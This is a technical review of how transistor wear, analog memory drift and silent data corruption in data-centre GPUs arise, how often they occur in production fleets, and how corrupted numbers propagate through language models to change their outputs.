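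Landeros Muñoz, Valero and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gated-CNN* that inversion also has a drawback: it makes cells change value more often, which increases hot-carrier aging in the n-type transistors. They studied the memory that holds activations. When they made the same number of bits permanently faulty in this memory and in the weight memory, the activation faults reduced accuracy more, even with only 0.001 percent of bits affected.

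Activations are also far from balanced. In two of the eight networks that Landeros Muñoz and colleagues studied, the typical cell at every bit position stored a 0 more than 90 percent of the time. Reads were about 200 times as common as writes, so the transistors that connect the cells to the wires switched much more often than those inside the loop.

One proposed solution switches off unused memory banks and rotates the data among the banks. Over a simulated three-year life, it reduced the average threshold shift by 49 percent for BTI and by 68 to 85 percent for hot-carrier aging. For the most worn p-type transistor, the reduction was only 20 to 51 percent, depending on the network. That figure is more relevant to failures because the weakest cells fail first.

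None of these memory simulations ran a network on the aged cells, so they do not show how many cells would lose a bit or whether accuracy would fall. Error-correcting codes would also repair many isolated faults. Worn cells are probably most likely to fail when the chip lowers its supply voltage to save power, because the lower voltage further reduces a noise margin already reduced by aging.

### Why analog accelerators drift

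Analog in-memory accelerators do arithmetic inside the memory. Each memory device stores a weight as a conductance, a measure of how easily current flows through it. The chip applies a voltage that represents an input, and the current through the device is the voltage times the conductance, which represents the input times the weight. The currents from a column of devices add up on one wire, and a converter at the end of the wire turns the total into a digital number.

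A device set to 10 microsiemens passes 2 microamperes at 0.2 volts. If its conductance falls by 3 percent, it passes 1.94 microamperes, and the product is 3 percent too small. A logic gate would remove an error of that size, but nothing here pulls the current back to its correct value. Karfakis and Gupta (2026), in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, write the resulting error as

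$$e = s\,\Delta G\,u,$$

where ΔG is the change in the conductances, u is the input and s is the scale that converts conductance into weight. The converter may round away a tiny error, but in general the output changes continuously with the device.

Drift has two separate sources. The chip's transistors age through BTI and hot carriers, as they do in a digital chip. The material that stores the weights can also change by itself after the chip writes to it, usually over hours to months. Rewriting the weights resets this second kind of drift but does not repair the transistors.

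#### Transistor aging in analog arrays

In *Older and Wiser*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2024) simulated transistor aging in a 45-nanometre chip that uses ordinary memory cells for analog arithmetic. Cells storing a 1 drain charge from a shared wire, and the drop in voltage shows how many there are. Hot-carrier aging makes each cell drain less charge. In one example, 15 cells on a wire store a 1, and their threshold voltages have risen by 0.2 volts. The voltage drop shrinks by about 0.12 volts, and because the converter counts in steps of 0.01 volts, the result is wrong by 12.

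A factory test that reads the cells one at a time could miss this, since each cell still returns the correct bit. Normal wear is much smaller than in the example. Lin and colleagues calculated shifts of 8.3 millivolts after five years and 11.4 after ten, at 1.2 volts and 50 °C. An image classifier lost at most 1 percent of its accuracy with 8-bit weights and at most 0.5 percent with one-bit weights. The calculation leaves out BTI, so the total effect could be larger.

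Lin and colleagues also proposed aging chips on purpose, to protect a model from theft. According to their aging model, about 15 days at 2 volts would raise a transistor's threshold by roughly half a volt. They trained networks to work on a simulated chip with a secret pattern of badly worn cells, and to fail on any other. The networks kept almost their original accuracy on the worn chip and scored about 10 percent, no better than guessing, on a normal one. The result shows that the same weights can behave very differently on a new chip and an old one, although an ordinary network would not depend on wear this strongly.

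Transistors in the converters and other analog parts also age. *Extending Silicon Lifetime* lists remedies such as trimming currents and cancelling offsets, which amount to measuring a circuit's error and subtracting it.

#### Drift in the memory material

The storage material usually drifts much faster than the transistors. Phase-change memory stores a weight by melting a small volume of material and letting it cool into a mixture of crystal and glass. The glass slowly relaxes, and its conductance typically falls as

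$$G(t) = G(t_0)\left(\frac{t}{t_0}\right)^{-\nu}.$$

With an illustrative ν of 0.05, a device loses about 48 percent of its conductance between one minute and one year after programming. The chip could correct for this by multiplying each output by 1.9 if every device lost the same share. Because ν varies between devices, one with ν = 0.04 would hold a weight 14 percent too large after that correction, and one with ν = 0.06 would hold a weight 12 percent too small.

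It therefore helps to correct each column separately. *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory* describes a way to do this with batch normalization, a step in many image classifiers that rescales values using averages stored during training. The method runs some images through the drifted chip and updates those averages. With weights measured from real devices, it kept one image classifier's accuracy above 93.5 percent for a day, 0.9 percent better than a single correction for all columns. For a larger classifier, 1,300 images were enough to raise accuracy by 7 percent after a simulated year. Most language models don't use batch normalization, so they need a different correction.

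Brazzini, Filippeschi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Impact of Retention Loss on Inference Accuracy*, tested another kind of memory, which stores a weight as charge on an isolated gate inside a transistor. They built an array in a 65-nanometre technology, programmed it and measured the currents over 60 days at room temperature. Charge leaked away, which lowered the threshold voltage and raised the current. This shift is opposite to that of ordinary aging, and it comes from lost data rather than damage to the transistor.

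Two image classifiers were then simulated with the measured drift. Of the two corrections for this drift, one updates the batch normalization averages and the other adjusts the voltage used to read the cells.

| Days after programming | VGG-10, averages only (%) | VGG-10, both corrections (%) | WideResNet, averages only (%) | WideResNet, both corrections (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 93.7 | 93.7 | 82.1 | 82.1 |
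| 10 | 91.3 | 92.5 | 77.4 | 80.3 |
| 30 | 86.9 | 92.2 | 70.8 | 79.6 |
| 60 | 59.6 | 91.4 | 45.9 | 78.3 |

The averages alone could not compensate for two months of drift. With both corrections, the networks stayed within about 4 percentage points of their reference accuracy, but they got slightly worse each month.

Resistive memory, whose conductance changes when a voltage rearranges atoms in a thin film, also drifts. In the model that *VeRA+* (2026) uses, the average change grows with the logarithm of time, so it is only about 1.5 times as large after a year as after a day. The paper's proposed correction adds small digital vectors without changing the memory. The amount of drift depends on the material. *High-accuracy inference using HfO$_x$S$_y$/HfS$_2$ Memristors* (2025) reports drift of less than 3 percent in one experimental material, compared with up to 30 percent over the same time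 in a model based on thousands of more conventional devices. *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads* (2026) reports much less drift than usual in phase-change devices.

Karfakis and Gupta simulated larger models on resistive memory with 6-bit converters. One day after programming, the accuracy of Phi-4, a language model with 14 billion weights, had fallen from 74.4 to 27.0 percent. The loss came from converter and programming errors as well as drift. They raised accuracy to 72.2 percent without retraining by handling the constant part of each input digitally and spreading unusually large weights and outputs over many channels.

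An evaluation of an analog accelerator needs to state how long after programming it was run. *Toward Software-Equivalent Accuracy on Transformer-Based Deep Neural Networks With Analog Memory Devices* reports accuracy one month after programming and notes that a model updated every week needs to last only a week. If an operator recalibrates or reprograms the chip on a schedule, the most informative time to test is just before the next correction. The transistors continue to age despite these corrections.

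### From a simulated circuit to a data-centre GPU

GPUs and TPUs use digital arithmetic, so results on analog drift barely apply to them. The logic simulations are more relevant, but they cover far fewer calculations than a real chip performs. With full-size MNIST images, the digit classifier has about 25,000 weights, and classifying 500 images takes about 12 million multiplications. A TPU v5e, at 200 trillion operations a second, does that many in roughly an eighth of a microsecond. A fault that occurs once an hour on a real accelerator would almost certainly not appear in such a test.

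A bigger simulation cannot easily close this gap. Salamin and colleagues note that simulating the timing of a single inference in a deep network takes several hours, so they flipped bits at random in software instead. Because real timing errors depend on the inputs, random bit flips can estimate the average loss of accuracy but may miss a fault that affects only a particular kind of prompt.

The digit classifier's simulated clock cycle of 0.185 nanoseconds corresponds to 5.4 gigahertz, about three times the H100's boost clock. The simulated clock came from design software, whereas a manufacturer chooses a speed that its chips must sustain for years. The H100 is also a much larger and more complicated chip, so the difference does not mean that it has three times the slack.

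Some of the findings probably apply to a GPU's logic too. Accuracy can still collapse as delay increases over a narrow range, and slowing the clock slightly should remove most timing errors.

The least realistic assumption is that a whole circuit ages uniformly. The digit classifier lost accuracy because signals on many paths began arriving late at the same time. A GPU is more likely to start with one late path, which could corrupt an occasional sum for months while every other chip running the same model still computed correctly.

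## What production fleets show about faults that appear in service

Companies that run large fleets of AI chips regularly find some that have started to miscalculate, including some that had worked correctly for months. Estimates centre on about one affected chip in a thousand. The cause is much less certain. Many of these faults look like local defects that grew with use, and none of the fleet records links a fault in an AI accelerator to a raised threshold voltage. The clearest case of wear exceeding a chip's margin is in desktop processors.

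### Twenty-three faulty GPUs

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, examined 23 GPUs that had silently corrupted results at ByteDance. Ten failed in offline stress tests that ran real training workloads. The other 13 were found when language model training jobs running on them crashed or behaved strangely.

In one such case, engineers started the same training job ten times from the same saved state. The loss, a measure of the model's prediction error, jumped in the first two runs and stayed normal in the next two. It then jumped in four of the remaining six, at different steps than in the first two runs. A software bug would normally cause the jump at the same step each time, so the engineers stopped the job and took the suspect machines offline to look for a defective GPU.

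A quarter of the faults at ByteDance appeared during burn-in, before the GPUs entered service. Another quarter appeared within the first two months of service, 10 percent within six months and 40 percent around one year. Once a GPU began to corrupt results, its error rate typically rose, in some cases until the GPU failed permanently. Zheng and colleagues attribute the faults to cumulative degradation rather than manufacturing defects. They contrast this with earlier research on ordinary processors, which found silent corruption mostly in early stress tests.

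Defective GPUs differ widely in how often they fail. Zheng and colleagues repeated the same computation that had triggered the alarm and counted the wrong results. Some GPUs failed on every repeat, while the one that failed least often did so about once in 100 million repeats.

The errors also depended on the operation. The first wrong result appeared in an ordinary matrix multiplication on about 17 percent of the GPUs and in the attention step on 13 percent. On the rest, it appeared in other routines, some as simple as taking an average. Zheng and colleagues retested four GPUs that made errors in matrix multiplication, using several number formats, including BF16 and FP16 (both 16-bit), TF32 (a shortened version of the 32-bit format), and INT8 (an 8-bit integer).

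| GPU | General units, 32-bit | General units, 64-bit | Matrix units, BF16 and FP16 | Matrix units, TF32 and INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | correct | correct | correct |
| 2 | wrong | wrong | correct | wrong |
| 3 | correct | wrong | correct | correct |
| 4 | wrong | wrong | correct | wrong |

Language models do most of their arithmetic in 16-bit or shorter formats, so the fourth column is mildly reassuring. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the 32-bit and 64-bit circuits fail more often because they are larger, with more transistors that can fail.

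Faults could also depend on input values. On one GPU, 32-bit multiplication failed only when the inputs fell within particular ranges, so a test using other inputs would miss the fault. Its errors were smaller than 0.001, which later calculations could easily mask, while errors on another GPU were on the order of 10,000.

None of these faults showed up in the usual monitoring. Clock speeds, temperatures, performance counters and status registers looked the same as on healthy GPUs, and the number of memory errors that the error-correcting code reported was unrelated to the corruption. Adding software to inspect the intermediate results didn't reliably help, because it changed the timing of the work. On two GPUs, the error rate fell when this software was running.

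### Eighteen incidents in 35 million GPU-hours

The 23 GPUs show what faults look like but not how common they are, because Zheng and colleagues do not give the size of the fleet. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a second group at ByteDance used checksums and repeated computations to check calculations continuously during live training. In 35 million GPU-hours, the group confirmed 18 incidents of silent corruption on 13 GPUs. Only three caused a visible failure, such as a loss that was no longer a number. The other 15 would have passed unnoticed without these checks.

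Other checks, including periodic reruns of whole training tasks, found only one more faulty GPU. This suggests the detector missed few faulty GPUs, although the reruns could also miss a rare fault. The two ByteDance studies are not fully independent, because they share several authors and may include some of the same GPUs.

Lei and colleagues also tested conventional diagnostics on eight machines that had passed strict stress tests, entered the training cluster as healthy and later corrupted results. The GPU vendor's diagnostic suite, which runs for hours, caught two of the eight. Their own detector caught all eight when they ran a training task ten times on each machine. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the diagnostics, since the earlier stress tests had already removed the GPUs that such tools find easily. An earlier ByteDance report put the suite's success rate at about 70 percent,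 but Zheng and colleagues found that hardware diagnostics caught only 30 percent of their confirmed cases.

Seven of the eight faults were in arithmetic and one was in memory. In the memory case, a single bit of a stored number changed between the GPU writing it and reading it back, and the error-correcting code reported no error. In one of the arithmetic cases, Lei and colleagues traced the errors to execution unit 94. Its matrix circuits gave wrong answers, while its other arithmetic circuits handled the same inputs correctly. The matrix circuits were multiplying BF16 numbers, so these faults can affect 16-bit formats too.

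#### How often a faulty GPU errs

Another faulty GPU shows how hard it can be to reproduce an error. Lei and colleagues trained a small language model on it 50 times with identical settings, and only one run gave a different loss. They traced the fault to one matrix multiplication and repeated it 920,000 times. The correct result was −8.58 × 10²⁰, but the GPU occasionally returned a number near zero, a large positive number, or infinity.

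Lei and colleagues report an overall error rate of 2 × 10⁻⁹ but don't give its unit. The rate is probably per number in the output, since each multiplication produces a matrix of them. It can't be per multiplication, because 920,000 repeats would then produce about 0.002 errors on average. They saw three different wrong answers, which means at least three errors and a rate of at least 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ per multiplication. Without knowing the unit, researchers can't use the reported rate as a bit error rate in a fault-injection experiment.

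Every confirmed fault recurred on the same GPU, at intervals ranging from seconds to days. One GPU with a known memory fault passed every offline test immediately after a reboot. A month later the corruption returned, and the diagnostic tool detected the same fault. Passing tests after a reboot is therefore poor evidence that a GPU has recovered.

### Records from Google, Meta and Amazon

ByteDance's experience is not unusual. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 1,000 chips per million in Google's fleet corrupt data silently. Across eleven computing platforms, built in technologies from 22 down to 5 nanometres, the rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million. The newest platforms were not clearly better than the oldest, despite more factory testing. These figures are minimums because Google's tests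 don't find every bad chip.

In an engineering post from July 2025, Meta likewise gives a rate of about one fault per thousand devices. It adds that a device may start to fail computational checks only after months of use, and calls this "wear out". The post doesn't break the rate down by chip age or type, so it is unclear how many of the faults fit that description.

Amazon's evidence is more direct. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent corruption. They confirmed that some had been healthy at first and began to fail after being used for training. The provider can test a server only when no customer is using it, so a server that degrades early in a months-long training run may stay in use until the run ends.

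Error rates differed enormously among the 15 servers when Ma and colleagues trained a language model on each. Three servers made no errors. On the worst, almost 3 percent of the numbers output by the attention step were wrong. On the mildest server that did err, the fraction was less than one in 100 trillion, and only in part of the calculation.

#### When the faults began

A fault found in service may have been there from the start. Google tested newly installed machines of one type for a few days and caught only 12 percent of the defective ones. It found the other 88 percent after deployment, but many of these had probably been defective all along.

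Defective chips that Google returned to their manufacturers provide better evidence. About 29 percent failed tests they had previously passed, so they must have changed since leaving the factory. Another 28 percent had defects that the original tests could not detect. The manufacturers could not reproduce a fault in another 36 percent, and 7 percent were damaged in transit. Among the chips with a clear finding, about half had degraded in use. But Google returned fewer than a tenth of its defective chips and chose the ones that looked most interesting, so the share in the whole fleet could be quite different.

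Semiconductor Engineering's *Silent Data Errors Still Slipping Through The Cracks* reports a common industry belief that about 80 percent of silent corruption comes from defects present at time zero, which would leave about 20 percent for faults that develop later. Zheng and colleagues' figure of 75 percent is much higher, but it covers every fault found after burn-in, including any that burn-in missed.

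### Whether the faults are BTI or hot-carrier aging

Zheng and colleagues attribute the faults they observed to aging. Their timeline gives this some support, since faults kept appearing for a year and the error rates of affected GPUs tended to rise. The rising error rates are the stronger evidence, because a defect that never changed should produce errors at a steady rate under the same workload. Zheng and colleagues do not report how quickly the rates rose or on how many GPUs.

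The dates are harder to interpret because they show when ByteDance detected each fault, which may be long after it began. A GPU that fails once in 100 million attempts could easily have been defective from its first day and gone unnoticed for a year. The sample is also small. If the percentages refer to the 23 GPUs, the 40 percent found at around one year is about nine GPUs, and a single round of testing could have uncovered several of them.

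Even if the faults did develop in use, they may not have come from the two mechanisms that raise threshold voltages. The GPU vendor attributed them to resistance drift, in which electrical stress from repeated computation gradually changes the resistance of the circuits. A signal has to charge each wire it travels along, and higher resistance slows the charging, so the signal arrives late even if no transistor's threshold voltage has changed.

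The resulting error looks the same as one from a worn transistor. An engineer at Siemens EDA told Semiconductor Engineering that silent errors usually come from weak transistors or from "resistive opens", which are connections that conduct poorly. Both cause small delays that matter only on long paths and under certain voltages and temperatures, so the dependence on input values seen at ByteDance doesn't show which fault was responsible.

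#### What threshold shifts would predict

The timing of a fault is a rough guide to its cause. If the designer allowed for ten years of wear, an ordinary threshold shift should not make a transistor fail within a year. But some chips may leave the factory with a weak path that has almost no timing slack, and within months normal wear could make signals on that path arrive after the clock edge.

If the slack on such weak paths is spread evenly, each additional millivolt of shift causes the same number of failures, and failures accumulate in proportion to tⁿ, where n is the time exponent of the wear. The table compares this prediction for the first year of service with the faults that Zheng and colleagues found after burn-in. Faults found around one year are counted in the second half of that year.

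| | First two months | Two to six months | Six months to a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed at ByteDance | 33% | 13% | 53% |
| BTI, n = 1/4 | 64% | 20% | 16% |
| Hot carriers, n = 0.4 | 49% | 27% | 24% |
| Hot carriers, n = 1/2 | 41% | 30% | 29% |

The observed faults came later than expected from either BTI or hot carriers, and BTI fits worse. Delayed detection could explain the difference, and so could damage that speeds up with time, such as the thinning of a wire, since current becomes more concentrated as the wire narrows. The sample has too few GPUs to rule out hot carriers, but the comparison provides no evidence that threshold shifts caused the faults.

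Errors that stay confined to one execution unit, as with unit 94, are also weak evidence for a local flaw rather than chip-wide wear. One of ByteDance's GPUs took 50 times as long as normal to finish its 64-bit calculations, which is hard to explain by slower transistors because the clock sets the pace of the arithmetic.

Mitra and colleagues take a similar view of Google's fleet. They classify failures that develop in service as manufacturing defects that worsen with use. They do not expect end-of-life aging to be the cause, because these failures usually occur long before the end of the chip's expected lifetime.

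Because BTI partly recovers at rest, an engineer could help determine whether it caused a fault by measuring the delay of the faulty path under load, leaving the chip unpowered for a day and measuring again. A path slowed by BTI should be slightly faster, while one slowed by a damaged wire or by hot carriers should have changed very little. Neither ByteDance study reports such a measurement. The GPU that recovered after a reboot is weak evidence of BTI recovery because its fault was in memory, and a reboot can change which cells hold which data. The fault was also absent for a month, whereas much of the BTI that recovers during a short rest would return within hours of normal work.

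The best current explanation for most faults that develop in AI fleets is that a local defect grew. Threshold shifts may contribute by using up the little slack a marginal chip has left, but nobody has demonstrated this in a production accelerator.

### When ordinary wear did exceed the margin

The failures of Intel's 13th and 14th generation desktop processors are different because Intel itself attributed them to aging. It reached that explanation in stages during 2024. Hannaford (2024), in *July 2024 Update on Instability Reports*, wrote that returned processors had been exposed to an elevated operating voltage, caused by a faulty algorithm that made incorrect voltage requests. The algorithm was in the microcode, the processor's built-in control software. The update did not mention aging.

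Intel next reported that the effects of high-voltage events can accumulate and raise the minimum voltage a processor needs. In August it released an update that limits voltage requests above 1.55 volts. In its final account, in September, Intel traced the crashes to an aging clock circuit.

An example with invented numbers shows how wear can make a processor fail. Suppose it needs 1.20 volts to run reliably at a certain speed and its settings supply 1.25 volts, a margin of 50 millivolts. If wear raises the minimum to 1.27 volts, the processor becomes unstable at the settings that worked when it was new. Slowing the clock or supplying more voltage would restore it for a while.

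A fairly small excess voltage can use up a guardband quickly. Under the compact law with Wang's constants for negative BTI (m = 5.5 and n = 0.25), a voltage 10 percent too high makes a transistor reach a given shift about eight times sooner, so a guardband meant to last ten years would last only about 15 months. With m = 4.4, it would last just under two years. Intel's process has different constants, and its processors did not run at one fixed voltage, so this calculation shows only that the explanation is physically plausible.

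The extra stress seems to have been largely unnecessary. Hannaford reports that the last microcode update, which reduced voltage requests during idle and light use, changed performance by no more than the normal variation between test runs. Intel could have avoided that part of the wear with almost no loss of performance if it had found the problem earlier.

The pattern of damage also differed from the faults at ByteDance, because Intel saw the minimum voltage rise across multiple cores of an affected processor, as expected when the same vulnerable circuit ages in every core. A similar mistake in an accelerator's design or voltage control could weaken thousands of chips over the same few months. The fleet records show no sign that this has happened to AI accelerators, but a failure rate based on scattered individual defects would not predict it.

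### The odds for a model in service

The 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance allow a first estimate of how often a served model would end up on a faulty chip. Thirteen GPUs were faulty in that time, or one per 2.7 million GPU-hours (307 GPU-years). At that rate, a replica running on eight GPUs would have about a 2.6 percent chance per year of acquiring a faulty one, and a replica on 32 GPUs would have about a 10 percent chance.

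With only 13 faulty GPUs, chance alone leaves a range of roughly 1.4 to 4.5 percent a year for the eight-GPU replica. Lei and colleagues detected 13 of the 18 incidents in the first half of their deployment and five in the second, after they had removed many of the faulty GPUs. Some of these GPUs were presumably defective before monitoring began, and counting them as new faults makes the yearly rate too high. The five later incidents involved at most five GPUs in 17.5 million GPU-hours, which gives no more than about 2 percent a year for eight GPUs.

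Lei and colleagues' training jobs used around 10,000 GPUs. If the whole fleet was about that size, the monitoring would have lasted five months and found 1.3 faulty GPUs per thousand, which is close to the rates at Google and Meta. Ma and colleagues cite six interruptions from silent corruption during 54 days of Llama 3 training at Meta. That job used up to 16,000 GPUs, so there was about one interruption per 3.5 million GPU-hours. This is similar to Lei and colleagues' rate of faulty GPUs per GPU-hour, although an interruption is not the same as a faulty GPU.

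The number of faulty replicas at any moment depends on how quickly the operator finds them. A fleet of 100,000 GPUs would gain about 330 faulty ones a year at the ByteDance rate. If each stayed in service for a month, about 27 would be faulty at a time, affecting roughly 0.2 percent of eight-GPU replicas. Meta's slowest routine test covers its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days, so a month is realistic for a fault that the test can detect, but a fault that it can't detect could remain for years.

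Most faulty chips also make few errors. Google inserted checks into thousands of training workloads on accelerators it knew were defective. The median rate was 916,000 incorrect outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 45 days. A chip with that rate could answer requests for a month without a detectable mistake. At the other extreme, a chip with 3 percent of its numbers wrong would probably produce text so poor that users complained at once. The faults that matter most for evaluations lie between these extremes, with errors frequent enough to change a model's behaviour but too subtle for anyone to notice.

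#### From training to inference

Nearly all these accelerator records come from training, and for several reasons the fault rates may not apply to inference, which means answering requests with a finished model.

Training keeps every chip busy for weeks, while demand for a served model rises and falls. A serving chip also spends much of its time reading weights from memory when it generates text. This should reduce switching in the multipliers and therefore hot-carrier wear. But sudden bursts of requests could cause larger dips in the supply voltage and expose a path with little slack. Inference also relies more on short number formats, for which the evidence is mixed. The four GPUs in Zheng and colleagues' comparison made no errors in the 16-bit formats, but two failed with 8-bit integers, which some operators use to serve models more cheaply.

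During training, the weights change at every step, so a fault triggered only by particular values will probably cause an error eventually. A served model multiplies by the same weights in every request, so the fault might affect a large share of answers or none, depending on where those weights sit in the chip. It could also cause no errors for months until the operator loads a new model, which would make the new model look responsible.

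Faults are also harder to detect in inference, because an operator who serves a model usually has no correct answer to compare with. In training, engineers have a loss curve and can repeat a step on a second group of GPUs and compare the results. Meta warns that a persistent fault in inference can affect thousands of users and bypass policies on privacy or integrity, but it gives no figures on how often this has happened.

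The ByteDance timeline covers only about the first year of service, but some cloud operators have kept offering a GPU model for eight or nine years. Ordinary BTI and hot-carrier wear should be most dangerous late in that period, when the guardband is nearly used up. Detecting it would require a comparable record for chips that have served for five years or more, and no operator has published one.

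## How wrong results pass through a language model and change what it does

The fleet records describe faulty chips in detail but contain very little about the answers a model gives when it runs on one. Researchers study this with fault injection, in which they deliberately corrupt numbers while a model runs and compare its output with that of a fault-free run. The results depend heavily on which errors they inject, and real hardware errors are usually more complicated than one flipped bit.

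### What a corrupted number looks like

Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated one of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs gate by gate. They forced one wire at a time to a constant 0 or 1 (a stuck-at fault) and ran 63 small programs that add and multiply. More than three million hours of simulator time produced about 25,000 cases of silent corruption, containing 600 million wrong numbers. In another 28,000 cases, the program hung or raised an error.

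Just over half of the wrong numbers (50.7 percent) had become zero. Another 1.0 percent had become infinity or "not a number", the code a chip stores for an undefined result such as zero divided by zero. The other 48.3 percent were ordinary numbers with the wrong value, and fewer than 40 percent of those differed from the correct value in just one bit. Software that checks only for infinities and undefined results would therefore catch about one wrong number in a hundred.

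The zeros come mainly from faults in control logic, which can cancel a calculation so that its result never reaches memory. The simulated programs started with zeros in memory, so a missing result showed up as a zero. A server reuses memory from one pass to the next, so a missing result would probably leave an old number in place, which is harder to recognise as wrong.

Errors also tend to come in groups. A control fault often corrupted 20 to 75 percent of the output of one of the GPU's processor blocks. *LLM-PRISM* reports, for example, that in a simulated H100 a fault in a matrix unit corrupted three-by-three patches of numbers, flipping the same bit in each number, and a fault in a cache corrupted a whole row of a matrix.

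Wear delays signals rather than fixing a wire at 0 or 1. Tung and colleagues simulated stuck wires because commercial simulators generally don't support the more accurate fault models. They expect delays to produce similar patterns of errors, because errors from either kind of fault spread through the same gates to the same outputs. This is a good reason to expect the same numbers to go wrong together, but a weaker reason to expect the same bits to be wrong.

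In their simulation, flips became rarer toward the highest bits. *CREATE* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite for simulated late signals in a 22-nanometre systolic array at reduced voltage. The highest bits failed most often because they wait for the longest carries. A late signal affects only the long paths, while a stuck wire can corrupt any calculation that uses it. The results may also differ partly because the array adds integers, while many of the GPU tests used floating-point numbers. The timing simulation is the better guide to worn integer arithmetic, and it suggests larger errors.

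In floating-point formats, the size of an error depends mostly on whether it changes the exponent, the group of bits that sets a number's scale. In FP16, flipping the lowest bit of 0.5 changes it by about 0.0005, while flipping the highest exponent bit turns it into 32,768. BF16 has a longer exponent, so the same flip turns 0.5 into 1.7 × 10³⁸.

### From a wrong number to a different token

A transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, keeps a list of numbers for each token and passes it through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention step and a feed-forward step, and each step calculates adjustments that the model adds to the numbers in the list. Before each step, normalization rescales the numbers to a standard overall size. After the last block, the model scores the possible next tokens. If the software always picks the token with the highest score, an error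 changes the text only when it gives a different token the highest score.

Most single errors don't change a language model's output. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, flipped bits inside running instructions on a real A100 GPU, using six models with up to 3.2 billion weights. With one flip per run, 78.3 percent of runs gave the correct output. Most of the others crashed, often because the flip had corrupted a memory address. In one set of 3,000 runs per model, 200 runs in total, or about 1 percent, finished with wrong text. With eight flips per run, 85.6 percent of runs crashed or gave wrong output.

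The many crashes help an operator because they are easy to notice. Crashes are less likely when wear affects only a multiplier, because the address calculations then remain correct. In the same experiments, floating-point instructions accounted for 59 percent of the silent errors.

#### Where one flip does the most damage

*Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) measured how single flips affect accuracy. They tested three models with roughly 4 to 8.5 billion weights on thirteen tasks, injecting one flip per answer. The flip was either a computation fault, which changed one intermediate result once, or a memory fault, which changed a stored weight until the answer was complete. They injected it while the model was reading the prompt, producing the first token, or producing a random later token.

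The table shows the average loss for the three models on four of the tasks. BoolQ and ARC are multiple-choice tests, GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and HumanEval asks for short programs.

| Accuracy loss (points) | BoolQ | ARC | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the prompt, computation fault | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Reading the prompt, memory fault | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
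| First token, computation fault | 4.2 | 2.9 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| First token, memory fault | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| Later token, computation fault | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Later token, memory fault | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The largest average loss on any task was about 4.2 points for multiple choice and 5 points for longer answers. The first token is a weak point in multiple-choice tests because it contains the answer, and nothing after it matters. In longer answers, the damage also depends on which token the fault hits. When Huang and colleagues injected faults at different points in one GSM8K solution, accuracy stayed near 100 percent at most of them but fell by up to 10 percent at two. They suspect that such points are tokens that the reasoning depends on, such as a number used in the next step.

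A model that guesses on BoolQ gets half the answers right. As a share of the score above guessing, the largest BoolQ loss is 12.6 percent, compared with 11.8 percent for HumanEval, although the uncorrected losses are larger for programming than for multiple choice. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (2026) similarly found that correcting for chance reversed the ranking of tasks in a bit-flip study, with two-option questions losing more.

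Most of the damage comes from flips in one bit position. When Huang and colleagues flipped a chosen bit of an FP16 number while the Phi model was reading BoolQ questions, accuracy fell from 84.0 to 62.8 percent for the highest exponent bit and stayed above 80 percent for every other position. A random flip hits the highest exponent bit one time in sixteen, which alone would lower accuracy by 1.3 points on average. Random flips at this stage did lower Phi's accuracy by 1.3 points, so the average loss probably reflects one dangerous flip in sixteen rather than slight harm from every flip.

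Huang and colleagues also found that errors in the last three or four blocks did more harm than errors in earlier blocks, presumably because fewer blocks remain to dilute them, but the difference was only one or two points for Phi on ARC. In contrast, *ReaLM* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that injecting many large errors did more harm in earlier blocks, and the first block was the most vulnerable in Chai and colleagues' larger Llama model. A block's depth therefore doesn't reliably predict how much protection it needs.

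The studies agree more about the down matrix, which ends the feed-forward step. When Huang and colleagues injected faults there in Phi's last block, accuracy on BoolQ fell to 76.8 percent. They attribute this to the matrix's shape, which concentrates errors by compressing a long list into a shorter one. *ReaLM* offers another explanation, which also covers the weakness of the output projection in the attention step. The results of both matrices go into the list that the model normalizes next, so one huge value can affect every other number.

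In a common version of normalization, the model divides each number in the list by the list's root mean square. Suppose the list has 4,096 numbers with a root mean square of 1, and an error changes one of them to 10,000. The root mean square rises to about 10,000 / √4,096, or 156, and normalization shrinks the correct numbers to less than a hundredth of their proper size. An equally large error in the key projection does less harm because the quantized models in *ReaLM* store that projection's results as 8-bit integers, which limits how large a wrong value can be.

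### How many errors a model can absorb

*ReaLM* provided the range of tolerable bit error rates, from one in ten million to one in a thousand, that Xie and colleagues used in their aging simulations. The *ReaLM* experiments used two older open models, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-2-7B, with 8-bit inputs and 32-bit results. Xie and colleagues flipped high bits in the results of one kind of operation at a time and measured how quickly performance fell.

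The lower end of the range allows few errors per token. For each token, the output projections of LLaMA-2-7B produce 4,096 numbers in each of 32 blocks, or about 4.2 million bits. At a rate of one wrong bit in ten million, they would produce about two wrong bits every five tokens. At one in a thousand, an operation of the same size would produce about 4,200 wrong bits per token.

The damage depends on the size of the errors as well as their rate. Another *ReaLM* experiment varied the number of errors while keeping their total size fixed. Most operations tolerated a few huge errors or very many tiny ones, and did worst with a moderate number of medium-sized errors. The output projection and its feed-forward counterpart tolerated only tiny errors. Late signals mostly produce large errors, so these two operations are the most likely to be disrupted first on a worn chip.

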